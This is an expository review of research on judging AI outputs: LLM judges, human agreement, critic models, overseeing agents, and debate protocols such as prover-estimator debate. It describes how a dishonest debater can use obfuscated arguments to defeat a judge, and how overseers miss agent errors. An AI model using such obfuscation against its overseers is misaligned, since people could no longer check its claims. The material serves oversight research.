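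Rubrics break quality down into a list of criteria, which makes scores more consistent, but a judge gets no credit for noticing anything not on the list. How researchers validate the scores also matters. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people with research experience reviewed a model judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and called 97.5% of them reasonable. The reports being scored answered questions from DeepResearch Bench, where people judging independently had agreed far less. Some of the difference arises because accepting a score on one criterion is easier than choosing between whole reports. But people also tend to endorse a model's verdict once they have seen it, as the crowd workers who checked summaries did.

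A stricter test is whether a model reaches the same conclusion as people who have not seen its reasoning. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes a model judge whose instructions the researchers had adjusted until its scores were close to those of three experts. The judge then ranked three reports in the same order as people 61.11% of the time. Random guessing would match people's order about one time in six, so the judge did better than chance but still often disagreed with the people it was meant to imitate.

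Later outcomes can sometimes show whether an answer was right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, so that the researchers know the result but the model does not. This favours questions that somebody has managed to answer. Outcomes can also be a poor guide to the quality of the work, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion by luck and a good plan can fail. When the question is whether an AI system is safe to release, overseers need a judgement before the outcome is known.

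*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for questions that span several fields, where no single expert knows the answer. It estimates a model's accuracy using experts who can only rule out an option. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model chose the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 30% of them. But the method needs a fixed set of options, which an open-ended report does not have.

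### How reliable are human judgements of summaries?

Even a test suite can demand behaviour that nobody asked for, as some of the Django tests did. Human judgements of summaries can be a much weaker standard. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short model-written highlights of hotel descriptions. Crowd workers marked any passage that was incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Two workers marked each of 496 highlights, and the researchers compared the two resulting sets of marks, using an F1 score that would be 1 if they matched perfectly:

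| | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement (overlapping passage and same type of error) | 0.199 | 0.106 |
| Lenient agreement (overlapping passage only) | 0.340 | 0.284 |

Each set combines the marks of many workers, so these scores do not come from one unusually mismatched pair. Carelessness explains much of the disagreement. Only 24% of the workers passed attention checks that used highlights with obvious errors, such as views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. When experts at the hotel company reviewed 60 of the marks, they found no error in 32. A perfect judge scored against such marks would appear to miss about half of the errors.

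A poor judge can look adequate when the standard is how well people agree with each other. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and often gave nonsensical reasons. Yet on the shorter descriptions, its exact agreement with the two sets of human marks was 0.147 and 0.104, about the same as the agreement between the two sets.

#### Headache specialists against models

Careful expert judges avoid the problem of inattention, but they may value things that a rubric leaves out. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, asked ten specialists, with an average of about 22 years' experience, to each write a summary of 200 to 300 words on a different clinical question. Three models answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each specialist then judged all four summaries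 for five questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them. The work took more than 120 hours.

For correctness, completeness and conciseness, the specialists started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They rated usefulness directly.

| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
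| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists counted similar numbers of flaws in their colleagues' summaries and in those by Anthropic's Sonnet. They still preferred the human-written summary in 26 of 50 four-way comparisons, where an even split would have given it 12 or 13. The human and Sonnet summaries also differed more in usefulness than in the other scores, though the usefulness difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

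In comments that help explain their preference, the specialists said they valued summaries that interpreted the evidence instead of listing it, cited the most authoritative trials and guidelines, and used clinical judgement on disputed points. A critic trained to find the flaws listed in the rubric could reduce those flaws without adding any of these qualities.

Preference is also an imperfect standard. The judges identified the human-written summary 64% of the time, so a liking for human style may have influenced some choices. But one judge identified the human-written summary and still thought GPT-4o's might be more useful, because it gave dose ranges. The model summaries date from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

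### Can a critique point to a flaw that has no location?

Most critiques in the experiments pointed to a particular claim or a few lines of code. In longer work, the flaw may be an omission or a choice that affects everything after it. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, give the example of a researcher who leaves an AI agent to investigate overnight why step-by-step reasoning helps models on some tests but not others. By morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. The conclusion could depend on those two decisions even if every sentence in the final report is accurate.

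Some research agents also make most of their mistakes when combining sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined the components of AI-Q, Nvidia's system for writing research reports. The mistake rate was 3.8% when a component condensed one document and 62.0% when it summarised all the documents found for a query. A judge can check the first kind of summary against a single text, but needs to read all the documents to check the second.

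People find long records of an agent's work hard to review even when the task has a definite answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

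The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old interface that the agent was right. Participants in the studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

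Suh and colleagues built Atlas, software that shows an agent's decisions as a branching tree. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas and found the work less demanding. The browser study gives reason for caution about these self-reports, because it shows that people can feel surer without being more accurate.

#### Do critics work outside the tasks they trained on?

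A critic has an advantage over a tired reader because it can go through the entire record and compare distant parts. It can also point out omissions, which made up most of the additional flaws that raters found with critiques in 2022. There is some evidence that this skill extends to more than one kind of task, since CriticGPT was trained on code but also found problems that people recognised in "flawless" answers that were mostly not code.

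*Critique-Coder* (2025) reports a different kind of transfer. A model trained partly on judging solutions to programming problems scored an average of 4.0 points higher on logic puzzles than one trained only on solving the programming problems. The puzzles tested reasoning, not the ability to find flaws in other people's work.

Scientific peer review is closer to a task without a checkable answer. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a large study of GPT-4's comments on research papers. On average, 30.9% of GPT-4's points overlapped with those of human reviewers for papers in Nature journals, and 39.2% for papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Two human reviewers overlap about as much. GPT-4 may therefore be as good a critic as an ordinary reviewer, but the low overlap also suggests that any one reviewer, human or model, misses much of what others would raise. In one of the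 two projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human expert objected mainly to conclusions that the limited experiments did not support, and the agent's review of its own work contained a similar warning.

Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on about 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. A system of models commented on roughly half of the reviews, asking reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific or pointing them to parts of the paper they had overlooked. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The comments therefore measurably improved human judges' work on an open-ended task. But the system did not suggest new flaws, and a more informative review can still reach the wrong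 conclusion about a paper.

### What if the critique is as hard to check as the answer?

When a judge cannot tell whether a critique is right, debate can narrow the disputed claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one model defending a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now has to check only a version number.

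This works if the reviewer knows where the error is. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what happens otherwise. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors smaller than itself can choose some number X and make two claims:

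- RSA-2048 has no such factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no such factor of X or above.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim must be false but cannot say which, because that would require information about the factors that nobody can practically compute. The dishonest debater has replaced an easy question with harder ones. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

The judge cannot just side with whoever says this, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. Examining every step seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. Honest arguments were also long, and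 the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to decide for the honest side.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes what each debater has to do:

1. The prover divides a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
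4. The debate continues on that subclaim until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, the honest side has a 1% chance of picking the false step. An estimator can instead give each step a 99% probability of being true. If errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which a prover who cannot find the false step can rarely do.

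However, the same estimates also rule out a correct argument with 100 essential steps, because a judge can hardly distinguish 99% from 100%. The method therefore accepts only stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. In code review, this might mean having enough overlapping tests that doubt about any one of them barely affects the conclusion.

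Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against false arguments without much more computing power than its opponent. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The proof does not show how many important arguments are stable, and the method rejects true claims supported only by fragile arguments.

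Li, Xun and colleagues have since proposed a simpler version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Suppose a research agent claims that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. An opponent who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the agent lists only 50 papers, a single wrong one is enough to overturn the majority, but a random check would find it only 2% of the time. Under the new rules, the agent loses if the opponent points out that its argument is this fragile.

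With three levels of subclaims like those in the first example, one debate would catch a false claim at least one time in 64, even though the bottom level would have nearly a million subclaims (99³). Li and colleagues also proved that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In the earlier method, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

#### Do the guarantees hold for people and real models?

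Both methods assume that a person judges the final small claim correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Bowkis and colleagues add that evidence is often correlated. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Checking papers one at a time may never expose the shared assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods cannot combine such evidence properly.

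An early attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on QuALITY questions. The estimator's probabilities did not improve reliably, and the prover often produced subclaims largely unrelated to the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the method's incentives and what models can learn from them, and not just to the models' small size. Their experiment cannot establish this because they did not test large models. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, and they do not think the result refutes the theory.

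### What if judges want different things?

Two judges can agree on every fact in a report about housing policy and still disagree about its quality, because one cares more about rents and the other about green space. A critique that the report neglects green space would then decide the second judge's rating but barely affect the first's. If researchers average the two ratings, they train the model towards a compromise that matches neither judge's priorities.

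One reply is that many heated disagreements are partly about facts, and on those a judge with strong beliefs may still respond to evidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. They judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, before and after a three-round debate or a consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, which argued for a randomly assigned side. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

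| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 and 70.1 | 61.4 and 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 and 71.1 | 63.4 and 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 and 69.0 | 59.3 and 64.3 |

Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points. The 15.2-point benefit that the paper emphasises for people with mainstream views is the difference between their final scores with debate and with a consultant, and about half of it arose because the consultant misled them. When the consultant argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of these judges kept it.

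People's confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so even after a debate, people's confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

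Experts had checked the answers to the claims against scientific papers, so the experiment shows that debate can help people with different beliefs, but not that it can help people with different values. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael rejected the argument that a method for getting truthful answers would solve alignment by letting people ask the model what is right. Debaters may be able to establish how a housing policy would affect rents and parks, but the judge still has to decide how much each matters.

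Creative work raises the same difficulty, since readers of a story can differ without any of them being mistaken. No experiment appears to have measured whether critiques improve people's judgement of it. An experiment could score each judge against their own criteria instead of a common standard, and count a critique as useful if it helps people apply the criteria they already hold, but those criteria can change during the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while they watched the agent work, and the researchers had to adjust their scoring.
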